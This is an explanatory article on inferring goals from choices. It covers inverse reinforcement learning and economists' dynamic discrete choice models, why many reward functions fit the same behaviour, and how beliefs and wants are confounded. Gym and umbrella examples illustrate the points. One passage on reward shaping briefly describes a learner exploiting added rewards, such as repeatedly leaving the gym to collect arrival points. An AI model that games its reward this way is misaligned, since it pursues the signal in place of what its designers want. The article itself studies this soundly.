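# Inferring goals and values from observed choices: why many explanations fit the same behaviour

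## What does it mean to infer a goal from choices, and why is it an inverse problem?

Inferring a goal from choices means reasoning backwards from what an agent does to what it wants. People often do this, for example when they see a neighbour leave the house with a sports bag and conclude that she wants to keep fit. Computer scientists do it with demonstrations that humans give to robots, using a family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists do it with records of jobs, purchases and cars, using dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options, taking the future into account. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. They developed separately but arrived at similar mathematics, and both face the problem that several different goals can explain the same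 behaviour.

An observer can predict behaviour in familiar conditions by copying the past pattern, but knowing people's goals helps when conditions change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past records reveal little about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to compute how the same people would behave under other taxes. In these calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol was better for most citizens, for revenue and for emissions. Such a forecast depends on finding the owners' actual preferences, since other preferences could also match the old data.

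### Forward problems and inverse problems

An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from its effects. For example, a geophysicist might measure gravity at the Earth's surface to find out how mass is distributed below. The corresponding forward problem is to use Newton's law to calculate gravity at the surface from a known distribution of mass. More generally, if a process *A* turns an unknown cause *z* into a measurable effect *u*, so that *Az* = *u*, the inverse problem is to find *z* from *u*.

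The inverse problem is usually harder because different causes can have the same effect. A small, dense ball of ore and a larger, less dense ball with the same mass and centre produce the same gravity above ground, so a better gravimeter would not help distinguish them.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a problem to be "well-posed", which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes in its article *Ill-posed problems*. A solution must exist for every possible set of data, it must be unique, and it must be stable, meaning that small enough changes in the data make only small changes in the solution. Hadamard thought that any problem with a physical or technical origin had to satisfy all three, since it is unclear what a solution would mean physically if the slightest measurement error might overturn it. But many real problems, including some in gravimetry,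 turned out to be ill-posed, and mathematicians learned to work with them.

Goal inference has the same structure. The cause is a goal, together with whatever turns it into action, and the effect is behaviour. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a given reward, is the forward problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward from the behaviour.

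### A woman, her home and a gym

A woman is either at home or at the gym, and each day she stays or switches. When she is at home, she goes to the gym on 80% of days. When she is at the gym, she goes home on 50% of days. The problem is to infer from these choices what she wants.

The standard formal description of such a situation, a Markov decision process, has these parts:

- The states are the situations the agent can be in, written *s*. Here there are two, home and gym.
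- The actions are what the agent can do, written *a*. Here they are stay and switch.
- The transitions give the chance that each state comes next, written *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*). In the example switching always works, so every such chance is 0 or 1.
- The reward function gives each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it, written *r*(*s*,*a*). It is the formal stand-in for a goal, and here it consists of four numbers.
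- The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the next period counts relative to this one, written γ. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts for 90% of today's and the following day's for 81%.

Two further terms describe how an agent behaves in such a process and what it can expect from it:

- The policy is a full description of behaviour, the probability of each action in each situation, written π(*a*|*s*). Here π(switch|home) = 0.8 and π(switch|gym) = 0.5.
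- The value function is the total discounted reward the agent expects from a situation onwards, written *V*(*s*). It is the expected sum of today's reward, γ times tomorrow's, γ² times the next day's, and so on.

One more quantity joins the present to the future. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) = *r*(*s*,*a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *V*(*s*′), summing over the possible next states *s*′.

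An observer could estimate the woman's policy by counting how often she makes each choice in each place. She keeps returning to both places (in the long run she starts about 38% of her days at home), so the observed shares approach the true probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows this for agents of this general kind. The example gives the observer the exact probabilities, 80% and 50%, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to scarce data.

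### Why her choices vary

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest *Q*, so it would mix staying and switching only if both had exactly the same *Q*. The woman mixes them in both places. If she were perfectly rational, her behaviour would mean that she never cares what she does, which seems unlikely given that she goes to the gym four days out of five.

The usual repair is to assume that she is noisily rational: she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. In symbols,

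π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/λ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*′)/λ), summing over all the actions *a*′ open to her.

λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is large, her choices approach coin flips, and as λ shrinks towards zero she almost always takes the best action. Under this assumption, how often she takes each action is evidence of how much she values it. At home she switches four times as often as she stays, so exp(value gap/λ) = 4, and the gap is λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ. At the gym she takes the two actions equally often, so the gap is zero.

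In the version that Cao and colleagues analyse, choices are noisy because the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, and λ is the weight on that bonus. Economists reach the same formula, as Rawat and Rust explain, by assuming that the chooser always picks the best action but reacts to things the observer cannot see. For example, the woman may stay at home on the days when her knee hurts. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the observer sees the same exponential pattern. The formula is therefore the same whether a 20% share of days at home reflects lapses or good reasons.

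Both accounts also change the value function to *V*(*s*) = λ ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/λ), which is a little more than the value of the best action. The excess is the bonus for unpredictability in one account and the benefit of being able to respond to the day's circumstances in the other.

### Wants, beliefs and planner

Each of the woman's choices depends on three unknowns: her wants, which the reward function represents; her beliefs about what her actions will lead to; and her planner, which is the rule, including its biases, that turns her wants into behaviour. She might go to the gym because she likes exercise. She might dislike exercise but wrongly believe that a friend will be there. Or she might go out of habit whenever her bag is by the door.

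The observer sees none of the three directly, and most methods make the problem manageable by assuming two of them. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows the transitions, the discount factor, the noise level λ and that the agent is noisily rational, so only the reward function has to be inferred. Rawat and Rust likewise say that both of their fields infer preferences by assuming that people are rational. An assumption about the agent's planner is called a behavioural model. In the gym example, the data are two percentages, and the observer supplies the behavioural model as an assumption.

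### An explanation that fits, and the only one that fits

Suppose the observer is given all of those assumptions, and they are true. The woman knows that switching always works, she is noisily rational with λ = 1, and her discount factor is 0.9. Only her wants are unknown. Here are two candidate reward functions, A and B.

| Choice | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
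| At home, go to the gym | 1.39 | 0 |
| At the gym, stay | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| At the gym, go home | 0.92 | 2.46 |

Under A, both places have the same value, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. At home, the reward for going to the gym is 1.39 (ln 4) higher than the reward for staying, so the probability of going is 80%. At the gym, the rewards are equal, so each option has a probability of 50%.

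Under B, the woman gets no reward for setting off. But the gym's value is 1.54 higher than home's, which again comes to 1.39 after discounting by 0.9, so she still goes on 80% of days. Once she is there, the gym's higher discounted value favours staying by 1.39, and the larger reward for leaving favours going home by 1.39. These cancel, so she leaves on 50% of days.

In A, the woman enjoys the outing and is indifferent once she arrives, while in B she goes for the sake of what comes afterwards, above all the trip home. Yet A and B are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same observations, so watching her for another year in these conditions would not favour either.

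Checking that an explanation fits is a forward problem. The observer computes the values, derives the policy and compares it with the record. Both A and B pass this check. To conclude that the woman wants what A describes, the observer would also have to show that no other explanation passes. Her reward function is not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

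### Which of Hadamard's conditions fail

In general, more than one reward fits the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind does not change this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity in the reward remains "regardless of how rich the data is". If the chooser is strictly rational, even a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this degenerate case among the field's main difficulties. Assuming noisy rationality instead rules out the zero reward, since a woman with no preferences would leave home on 50% of days, not 80%, but it does not rule out A or B.

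Whether any goal fits the observed choices depends on which goals the observer is willing to consider. Cao and colleagues prove that if any reward function is allowed, then for every policy that gives each action some chance, at least one reward function fits. Because a fit is then guaranteed, finding one is no evidence that the woman is noisily rational.

With a narrower class of goals, there may be no solution. Suppose the observer assumes that her reward depends only on where she is, not on what she does there. Staying and switching then differ only in where she will be next. When she is at home, she goes to the gym 80% of the time, which requires the gym to have the higher value. When she is at the gym, she stays 50% of the time, which requires the two places to have equal value. No reward function of this type fits both, so "she simply likes being at the gym" can't be a complete explanation,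 at least under this behavioural model.

Stability is the most mixed of the three because it depends on how close the observed frequency is to certainty. In the gym example, a change from 80% to 81% moves the value gap at home only from 1.39 to 1.45. A change from 99% to 99.9% moves it from 4.60 to 6.91, and an observer would need thousands of days to tell those two frequencies apart. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a central difficulty of the inverse problem, because errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward.

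*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes how recent work makes the problem well-posed by looking for the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour, instead of a single one. There is only one such set, so the solution is unique, but the observer still doesn't know which reward function in the set is the agent's.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves that, for strictly rational agents, a small error in the estimated transitions shifts the set of fitting rewards only slightly. The set depends on which actions the agent ever takes, not on how often, because a strictly rational agent who takes an action even once in a thousand days must consider it as good as any alternative. A single slip, read as a deliberate choice, can therefore change the set. The stability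 guarantee also fails under some popular restrictions on the reward. When reward may depend only on the state, Metelli and colleagues construct a case in which an arbitrarily small change in the transitions moves the set by at least 1, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

### Where the question came from

Economists were already reading preferences off purchases, under the name of revealed preference, when control engineers came to the inverse problem from their own side. An engineer normally picks a cost, such as deviation from a course plus fuel, and derives the control law that minimises it, a control law being a rule that sets the controls from the measured state of the machine. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, turned this round: given a control law, find all the costs for which it is optimal. (Kalman was not alone in asking. A RAND report, *An Inverse Problem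 in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, starts from an optimal policy and looks for the criteria that lead to it.)

Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. A stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its "return difference" is at least one in size at every frequency. Roughly, this means the feedback never amplifies the effect of variations in the machine's components. Control laws that fail this test can still keep a machine steady, but they minimise no cost of that kind. Whether the inverse problem has a solution was therefore an open question for any given control law from early on.

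Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to an introduction to the subject on LessWrong, one motive was that scientists can't look up the reward function of a human or animal, so they have to infer it from behaviour. Another was that a machine learning a task from a demonstrator may do better if it first learns what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with already recognising that the problem was ill-posed. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell developed methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The key issue was that a large set of reward functions make the same observed policy optimal.

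## How many reward functions fit the same choices if the chooser is rational?

Infinitely many reward functions fit the same choices, even when the chooser is perfectly rational and the observer knows everything about her except what she wants. These functions have some features in common, and choices can reveal only those features of her goal. The functions share more when the chooser is noisy, meaning that she sometimes errs, so a noisy chooser reveals more about her goal than a perfect one does.

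### A chooser who never errs

Suppose the woman in the gym example stops wavering. She always goes to the gym from home and always stays once she is there. Her reward depends only on where she is, so it consists of two numbers, *R*(home) and *R*(gym). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal.

The derivation is short. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the rule that a rational agent takes the action with the highest *Q*. Today's reward is the same whatever the woman does, because it depends only on where she already is, so it drops out of the comparison. Only the future is left. Her actions are optimal if and only if, in every state, they lead to a future at least as valuable as any alternative would:

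*P*₁*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V* for every alternative *a*.

Here *V* lists the value of each state, *P*₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the actions she takes, and *P*ₐ is the same table under an alternative. The values depend in turn on the rewards. Someone who keeps to the observed policy collects *R* today, expects γ*P*₁*R* from tomorrow and γ²*P*₁²*R* from the day after, and so on. This series adds up to (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Substituting it for *V* gives Ng and Russell's condition:

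(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every alternative *a*.

This is a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the agent passed up. For the woman, they all require the gym's reward to be at least as large as home's. With γ = 0.9, staying at the gym for ever is worth 10 × *R*(gym) and starting from home is worth *R*(home) + 9 × *R*(gym), so the first is at least as large as the second exactly when *R*(gym) ≥ *R*(home). Rewards of 1 for the gym and 0 for home therefore fit, and so do rewards of a million and minus a million.

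A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero whatever the policy or the environment. A reward of 5 everywhere also satisfies it, because every future is then equally good. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude these rewards but not nearly constant ones, such as 0.001 for the gym and 0 for home.

If the reward may also depend on the action, another explanation is always available: the woman wants to do precisely what she does. Give her one point for the observed action in every situation and nothing for any other, and the observed policy is optimal. Cao and colleagues mention rewards of this kind as a sign of how little can be said about a perfectly rational agent. (The points need to be equal across states. A much larger prize at the gym could tempt a woman who always stays at home to go out.)

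Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit: prefer the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the rule assigns 1 to the gym and −1 to home. This answer is definite, but the wide margin comes from the rule, since a woman who slightly prefers the gym and a woman who can't stand her own home would make the same choices.

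### Rewards that cancel out

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policies are best, in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying reward shaping, in which programmers add extra rewards to speed up a machine's learning. This is often done, but the extra rewards sometimes change what the machine learns to do. For example, if someone gave the woman a point each time she arrived at the gym, she would have a reason to keep leaving so that she could arrive again. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form.

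The safe form is called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, the state's potential, and add this to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose the gym has potential 10 and home has potential 0, with γ = 0.9. The woman then gets an extra 9 on the day she sets off for the gym and loses 10 the day after. These cancel, because a loss of 10 tomorrow counts as a loss of 9 today. If she stays at the gym, she still loses the 10 but gets another 9, which the following day's loss cancels in turn. Over her whole future, all these gains and losses cancel except −Φ of the state she started in. Her choices can't affect that term, so the total for every policy changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

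*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or applying potential shaping never changes the agent's best policy, but any other change to the rewards can, unless more is known about the environment.

When the observer does know the environment, the set of rewards that suit a perfectly rational agent is larger still. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the full set in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each state can have any value, provided that each optimal action earns exactly the reward needed to give its state that value and every other action earns less than it would need to do so. For the unwavering woman, if home is worth 0 and the gym 10, going to the gym must earn exactly −9 and staying there exactly 1, while staying at home can earn anything below 0 and going home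 anything below 10. But the values 0 and 10 were arbitrary, so all four rewards can change, and her behaviour rules out whole regions of possible rewards without fixing the size of any of them.

### A noisily rational chooser

If the woman is again noisily rational, with her original choice frequencies of 80% and 50%, those frequencies determine the gaps between the values of her options. This gives the observer equations rather than just inequalities.

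The equations still don't determine how high the *Q* values at the gym are. Her choices there depend only on the gap between the *Q* of staying and the *Q* of leaving, so if both rose by 10, she would choose exactly as before. Her choices at home don't reveal the level either, because a lower reward for going to the gym can offset a higher value of being there.

Cao and colleagues turned this into an exact description of the set, in their Theorem 1. Take the observed policy π and choose any value function *v* at all, one number per state. Then exactly one reward function produces that policy and has *v* as its value function:

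*f*(*s*,*a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *v*(*s*′) + *v*(*s*), summing over the possible next states *s*′.

The first term comes from the record and is lower for actions the agent takes more rarely. The other two come from the observer's free choice of *v*. The reward is lower for an action that leads to a valuable state, because getting there is already a reason to take it. It is higher for an action taken in a valuable state, because the reward has to help account for that state's value.

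To see why the formula works, add the discounted value of the next state to *f*, which gives *Q*. The middle term cancels, leaving

*Q*(*s*,*a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*).

Within a state, *v*(*s*) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the remaining term reproduces the observed probabilities. The proof also has to show that *v* is the value function for *f*. Putting this *Q* into the formula for a noisily rational agent's value, λ log Σ exp(*Q*/λ), gives back *v*(*s*), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao and colleagues show that no other value function fits. The largest amount by which another function could exceed *v* is at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive amount when γ is below 1. The same argument rules out a function that falls below *v*.

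The formula also produces every reward function that fits the choices. Each one has a value function, and substituting that function for *v* gives back the original reward function.

The last two terms are potential shaping again, with Φ equal to −*v*. Shaping is the only way to change the reward and still fit the choices of a noisily rational agent in a known environment, whereas it was one of several ways for the perfectly rational agent.

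### Counting the free numbers

Cao and colleagues also give a quick way to see how large the set is. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The policy supplies only *k* − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state. The gym example has four rewards and two observed frequencies, so two numbers are free. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards and 400 observed frequencies, so 100 numbers are free.

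One of the free numbers doesn't matter, because raising *v* by the same amount everywhere only adds the same constant to every reward. In the gym example, this leaves one number that matters, the difference in value between the gym and home.

A fixed end date doesn't by itself remove the freedom to choose among reward functions. If the woman's gym membership runs out on a known day and her wants may change from day to day, Cao and colleagues' formula still lets us freely choose a separate number for each place on each day before the end.

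All of this assumes that the noise level λ is known. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that we can't separate λ from the scale of the rewards using choices alone. If a woman's noise and rewards both doubled, she would behave the same way, so we can't tell whether she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares little and chooses carefully. By convention, researchers set λ to 1 and measure rewards in those units.

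### Three women with the same habits

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives the rewards below. Home has a value of 0 in every column, and only the gym's value differs.

| Choice | Gym worth 0 | Gym worth 10 | Gym worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| At home, go to the gym | −0.22 | −9.22 | 8.78 |
| At the gym, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 | −1.69 |
| At the gym, go home | −0.69 | 9.31 | −10.69 |

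When the gym is worth 0, the future adds nothing, so each *Q* equals the reward. At home, exp(−1.61) = 0.2 and exp(−0.22) = 0.8, so she goes to the gym on 80% of days. At the gym, the two rewards are equal, so she leaves 50% of the time.

When the gym is worth 10, going there has a reward of −9.22 and a discounted future value of 9, so its *Q* is −0.22. Staying at home still has a *Q* of −1.61, so she again goes on 80% of days. At the gym, staying has a reward of 0.31 and a discounted future value of 9, while going home has a reward of 9.31 and a future value of 0. Both have a *Q* of 9.31, so she leaves on 50% of days. The same calculation works for the last column.

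These would be very different people. The woman for whom the gym is worth 0 is the one from reward function A, who enjoys the outing and is indifferent once she arrives. (Adding 1.61 to each of her rewards gives A; they are negative only because the logarithm of a probability is. B belongs to the same family, with the gym worth 1.54 more than home.)

The woman for whom the gym is worth 10 hates setting off, is nearly indifferent to being at the gym, and loves going home. She makes herself go out because she can't come home otherwise. The woman for whom the gym is worth −10 loves setting off and puts up with the return, which she dreads, so that she can set off again. An observer estimating how much the woman enjoys going to the gym could answer −9.22, −0.22 or 8.78, and each answer would fit the record equally well.

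Some comparisons come out the same in every column, such as the one between a two-day outing (to the gym today and back home tomorrow) and two days at home. With the second day discounted, the outing earns −0.85 and two days at home earn −3.06 in all three columns, so the outing is better by 2.21. The choices don't determine how that advantage divides between the way out and the way back.

van der Laan and colleagues use the general version of this fact. Within the environment where the agent made her choices, the difference in total reward between any two policies is the same for every reward function that fits. An analyst can therefore compute such differences with whichever one is most convenient, and the most convenient is the logarithm of the observed policy, as in the column where the gym is worth 0. They call it a "pseudo-reward", which seems the right name, since it serves for the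 calculation whether or not it describes what anyone wants.

Many standard methods implicitly make the assumption in that column. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, assumes that the probability of a whole course of action rises with the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this with their own formula and conclude that it amounts to assuming a constant value function, which implicitly treats the demonstrator as myopic.

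A result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how little inference such a reward involves. They prove that a common form of IRL, when it searches only among rewards that are logarithms of policies, is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the data. The inferred goal is then the behavioural record in different units. (They also extend the identifiability results from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as positions and steering angles, so the ambiguity doesn't come from the simplicity of examples like the gym.)

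### Rewards that depend on what happens next

So far the reward has depended on the situation and the action. People also care how an action turns out, and Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. This adds a second source of ambiguity, which they call *S*′-redistribution. An observer can move reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same.

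Suppose the bus to the gym breaks down one day in ten and leaves the woman at home. If both places are worth 0, the reward for setting off has to average −0.22. It might be −0.22 whether or not the bus breaks down, or it might be 1 on the days she gets there and about −11.2 on the days she doesn't. She is indifferent to a breakdown in the first case and finds it a disaster in the second, but she goes to the bus stop equally often in both. If the bus never breaks down, the reward for a breakdown could be any number, because it has no weight in the average.

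Two states, two actions and two possible next states now make eight rewards, and the two observed frequencies leave six of them free. Cao and colleagues note that letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality within one fixed environment, because the agent responds only to the average reward over next states. Skalse and Abate keep the extra detail because that average changes when the environment does. If the bus became less reliable, the two women would start to behave differently.

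When she plans, the noisily rational agent in Cao and colleagues' theorem takes into account that her future choices will be noisy too. In another common model, Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses noisily now but values the future as if she will act perfectly from the next step on. Skalse and Abate prove that under either model, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution.

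The ambiguity therefore has the same form in both models, but the two models fit a given record with different rewards. If the woman were Boltzmann-rational, then with the rewards in the column where the gym is worth 0, she would leave home on 76% of days and leave the gym on 56%, instead of 80% and 50%.

For both noisy models, every reward function that fits the choices ranks all possible policies in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. A perfectly rational agent's choices reveal less. Skalse and Abate prove that even if she shows the observer every optimal action, her choices generally don't determine how the inferior policies rank against one another. If several actions are equally good and she always takes the same one, the observer can't tell the others from worse actions, so her choices may not even determine which policies are optimal.

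So occasional errors are informative only because the observer assumes an exact law for them. Systematic biases follow no such known law, and they create a separate ambiguity.

### The same result in economics

Economists had most of this two decades earlier. In dynamic discrete choice models, John Rust stated in 1994 that the data generally do not identify people's preferences. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then measured how far short the data fall. They prove that an economist who knows every choice probability still has to supply three things from outside:

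- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the hidden influences on each choice;
- the preferences, now and in the future, for one reference option.

Once these are fixed, exactly one set of preferences for the other options fits the data. If any of these is fixed differently, another set of preferences always fits equally well. Magnac and Thesmar conclude that the utility functions are "far from identified".

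The rewards for the reference option, one per state, correspond to the *n* free numbers in Cao and colleagues' theorem. In the gym example, suppose the reference option is spending tomorrow at home, which means staying when the woman is at home and leaving when she is at the gym. If the reward for both is zero, then going to the gym earns 2.21 and staying there earns 0.82. Any other pair of rewards for the reference option would lead to a different pair for the other two actions. Economists commonly normalise rewards by fixing the free numbers by assumption.

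The 2.21 is again the advantage of the two-day outing. Magnac and Thesmar prove that, once the discount factor and the distribution of hidden influences are fixed, the data determine one kind of comparison. It compares choosing some option now and the reference option next with choosing the reference option both times. For the woman at home, that means comparing the outing with staying in for two days.

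Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two fields' models predict exactly the same policy when they have the same reward and discount factor and use matching conventions for the scale and average of the hidden influences. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the non-identification result and restates it in reinforcement learning terms: two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues state the same equivalence.

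The economists' list is longer than Cao and colleagues' because the economists treat more things as unknown. The distribution of the hidden influences matters because it determines what preferences the choice frequencies imply. An 80% share implies a value gap of 1.39 under the exponential rule, but a gap of 0.84 if the difference between the hidden influences on the two options follows a standard normal curve.

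Choices alone can't show what a person's discount factor is, or even whether the person thinks about the future at all. Magnac and Thesmar cite a result by the economist Charles Manski that any model of people who look ahead predicts the same choices as some model of people who don't. In the gym example, when both places are worth 0, the future adds nothing to any option, so the rewards in that column produce 80% and 50% whether the woman's discount factor is 0.9 or 0.

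Magnac and Thesmar leave people's beliefs off their list of unknowns because they assume that people have perfect expectations. Under this assumption, each person's beliefs about the consequences of an action match the true probabilities, which an economist can estimate from the data. Magnac and Thesmar call perfect expectations "quite a strong assumption".

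## Can choices separate what someone wants from what they believe?

Choices alone usually can't separate wants from beliefs. How hard a person works to avoid an outcome depends on both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would mind it, so mild dislike of an event she thinks likely can produce the same behaviour as dread of one she thinks unlikely. In the gym example, the observer knew that the woman was right about what her actions would lead to. Without that knowledge, the observer has to infer both her beliefs and her wants from the same choices.

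### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that would start from their choices and make no claims about their minds. At the time, economists described consumers with a utility function, which gives each option a number for how much the person wants it, much as a reward function does. Many of them thought that nobody could measure utility. Samuelson hoped to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes).

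The replacement was revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson added the condition that she must not then buy the second when she could afford the first. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how the programme led to an outcome Samuelson had not intended. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition and showed that the theory then had the same implications for demand as the utility theory it was meant to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

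By Afriat's theorem, a set of purchases fits some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A preference is strict if the shopper could have bought the other basket and had money left over.

Suppose coffee costs 1 and cake costs 2 in the first month, and the prices swap in the second. One shopper buys two coffees and four cakes in the first month, then four coffees and two cakes in the second. She spends 10 each time, although the other month's basket would have cost her only 8. She has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, so she fails the test. A second shopper buys the same two baskets in the opposite order. She passes because she spends 8 each time, when the other basket would have cost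 10.

Passing the test leaves many utility functions in play. Afriat's construction gives each purchase *i* a utility *U*ᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which stands for how much an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. (This λ has nothing to do with the noise level.) For every pair of purchases, the numbers must satisfy

*U*ⱼ ≤ *U*ᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket *j* at prices *i* − cost of basket *i* at prices *i*).

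For the second shopper, with both λs set to 1, this requires only that the utilities of her two baskets differ by no more than 2. She may prefer either basket or like them equally, and these possibilities lead to different forecasts. If each good later costs 1 and she has 6 to spend, the function that Afriat's method builds from equal utilities predicts three coffees and three cakes. If the first basket's utility is higher by 2, the method predicts four coffees and two cakes, and if the second's is higher by 2, two coffees and four cakes.

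### What the chooser thinks she is choosing

The test does not take beliefs into account. Beck points out that models of consumer choice usually assume shoppers have all the relevant information about what they are buying. Beck borrows an example in which this assumption fails. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would probably make bad predictions about Sam's next meal.

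The philosopher Daniel Hausman concluded from such cases that a choice reveals a preference only given the chooser's beliefs. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thinks its defenders reasonably wanted economics to be testable, but mistakenly concluded that it must never refer to subjective states. Some defenders hold that a preference is just a pattern of choices, in which case there is no further state to refer to. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, objects that Hausman concedes too much, since choices would not reveal preferences even to an observer who knew the chooser's beliefs, partly because people make mistakes.

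Even the idea of consistent choice depends on how the chooser sees the options. One standard consistency condition is that if someone picks *x* over *y*, adding a third option *z* should not make her pick *y* over *x*. The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which sensible people violate it. In one, a party guest choosing between a small and a large slice of cake picks the small one because she doesn't want to take the biggest. If the host added an even larger slice, she would pick the original large one. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of going home, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

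The two reversals have the same form but different causes. The cake eater reverses her choice because she wants to avoid being greedy, and her beliefs stay the same. The offer of cocaine changes what the visitor believes about his host, but not what he wants. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

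An observer can make both people's choices consistent again by describing the options in more detail, for example as "the largest slice" and "tea with someone who keeps cocaine". But the observer needs a view about what matters to the chooser to know which details to include. With no limit on the details, every choice is from a new set of options, so no record of choices could be inconsistent.

### An umbrella

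A commuter decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it causes her 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet causes her *L* units. She believes the probability of rain is *p*, so the expected annoyance of leaving the umbrella at home is *pL*. She takes it when *pL* is greater than 1.

An observer sees a woman take an umbrella. She may think that rain is as likely as not and mildly dislike getting wet, with a probability of rain *p* = 0.5 and a loss from getting wet *L* = 4. Or she may think that rain is unlikely and hate getting wet, with *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 20. In both cases her expected loss without the umbrella is *pL* = 2, which outweighs the trouble of carrying it, so she takes it.

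Measuring her behaviour more precisely doesn't help. The observer could give her heavier and heavier umbrellas, and would find that she stops taking them once carrying costs more than 2. That establishes that *pL* is 2, which is as much as her choices can reveal about that morning. The observer now knows the product exactly and still can't tell what either factor is. (The same goes for an AI system whose model of the world is unknown.)

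The two explanations predict different choices when her beliefs change. If she sees that it is already pouring, *p* is 1 under both explanations, and she would carry an umbrella that costs up to 4 if the first is right and up to 20 if the second is.

### Bets on the weather

The traditional way to find out *p* is to offer a side bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains, and the observer finds the highest price the commuter will pay for it. If she pays *c*, she gains 1 − *c* when it rains and loses *c* when it doesn't. Let *m* be what a little extra money is worth to her, which may differ between rain and shine. At her highest price, the possible gain and the possible loss balance:

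*p* × *m*(rain) × (1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*) × *m*(shine) × *c*.

If money is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather, the two *m*s cancel and *c* equals *p*. A top price of 50 pence then means she thinks the chance of rain is one half, and since *pL* is 2, *L* must be 4.

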